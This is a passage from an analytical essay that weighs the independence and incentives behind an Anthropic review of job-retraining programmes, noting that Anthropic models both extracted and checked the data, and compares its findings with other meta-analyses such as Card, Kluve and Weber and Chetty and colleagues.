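Other reviewers in this field have used safeguards that Anthropic could easily copy. Arnold Ventures' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* discloses that Howard Rolston, a consultant to the foundation's evidence team, had helped to design the Year Up trial and therefore took no part in reviewing it. Straight Talk on Evidence printed a comment from the Year Up study's lead author beneath its appraisal, followed by a short reply. Anthropic could have invited a similar comment from a sceptic, or from a training provider who thought the average unfair.

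The review has also had little public scrutiny. Apart from Work Shift's summary, the most detailed account is The Stochastic Parrot's, which raised no flags. Claude Opus 5 made that assessment, so one Anthropic model extracted the review's data and another cleared the result.

Massenkoff also coauthored a later report, which was received more critically. In it, Anthropic reported in October that AI agents had reduced its own hiring of junior technical staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers quoted by *The Guardian* questioned that report's motives and framing, and the newspaper noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. Those researchers were not criticising the retraining review, but a listing would give the company a reason to care about how powerful its products appear.

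### What Anthropic stood to gain

The finding arguably suited Anthropic. In a January essay, according to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AI as a general substitute for human labour that could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid people. Retraining could not help much in such a world, so a review that finds it inadequate makes his warning more persuasive and perhaps makes the technology seem more powerful to investors. The finding also agreed with the company's stated view, since its June framework had already called the record of government retraining mixed.

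Anthropic is also involved in worker training. Work Shift reported earlier in 2026 that the company had partnered with the Gates Foundation on work that includes career guidance for people retraining and tools to link training programmes with employment data. Anthropic was to contribute money, technical support and Claude credits. A recommendation to measure training programmes more rigorously would create more demand for the data tools.

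On the other hand, retraining is a very convenient remedy for AI companies because it costs them almost nothing, doesn't restrict deployment, and leaves the work of adapting to displaced workers. A review that found large, reliable gains from retraining would have helped the industry reassure worried legislators, but Anthropic published the opposite finding.

The finding also weakens part of Anthropic's plan. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, the company's framework treats retraining and longer income support as necessary once unemployment reaches about 10%. Two months later, its review suggested that existing retraining programmes would barely lower unemployment that high.

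On balance, the review's finding that training falls short looks more harmful than useful to Anthropic as a seller of AI. It does help Anthropic argue for larger programmes, some of which would cost the company money. The recommendation suits Anthropic better than the finding does, because the finding is also a natural argument for taxes or limits on deployment, but the review mainly recommends better training.

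### How the findings compare with other reviews

Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes from around the world and checked for publication bias. Average effects were close to zero soon after people finished a programme but grew two to three years later, particularly for programmes that built skills. Shiferaw, Dolfin and Streke (2024) pooled more than 1,800 estimates from 191 evaluations of programmes for people on low incomes in the United States and Canada, and found modest average effects. In Britain, the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth screened almost 1,000 studies, kept the 71 that met its standards, and found that around half showed gains. It calls the effect of training on earnings and employment positive but modest.

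These teams worked in different years and under different rules, and Anthropic's average falls well within the range of theirs, which is good evidence against a slanted result. The evidence would be stronger if the reviews were fully independent, but Shiferaw's team probably included many of the same American trials as Roodman and Massenkoff, so any flaw in those trials would affect both averages.

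Studies disagree about how the effects of retraining vary with time and economic conditions, which matters for AI. Card and colleagues found that gains grow over the first few years, whereas the employment figures in The Stochastic Parrot's account shrink. The difference may come from the mix of programmes, since Card's team drew on many countries and did not require random assignment. They also found that programmes are more likely to help in a recession, which would be encouraging if AI caused mass unemployment. Hyman and colleagues found gains concentrated in the years when employers were most short of workers, which would be discouraging. Few if any of the trials since 1973 took place in conditions like an AI-driven collapse in demand for office workers, so the forecast that training would fall short is an extrapolation, though a sensible one.

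Chetty and colleagues largely support the review on sector programmes. They found the largest earnings gains in programmes that placed more people in jobs in the target industry, and the gains lasted after people left those first jobs. They also found that a single programme's effect varies a lot between places and years, which helps to explain why copies of a programme fail. They too have a stake, which they disclose. Chetty leads an organisation that invests in training programmes, and the study's funders include the Gates Foundation, Anthropic's partner, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's founder and his wife. Because Chetty would gain if training looked good, the team's evidence that its effects are uneven is more convincing.

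Reviewers without industry money can also miss good evidence. A Brookings article points out that reports from the What Works Clearinghouse, the federal archive of education studies, often omit studies released in the year before publication, and sometimes in the two or three years before. Its reports on Project QUEST and Year Up could therefore leave out the newest results. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic's review includes trials up to 2026.

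The agreement between reviews doesn't show that Anthropic's review asked the right question. Card's team, Shiferaw's team and the British teams all set out to measure what training and employment programmes do for the people in them. They did not compare training with slower deployment of AI, and nobody would have expected them to, because they weren't writing for a company that decides how fast to deploy it.
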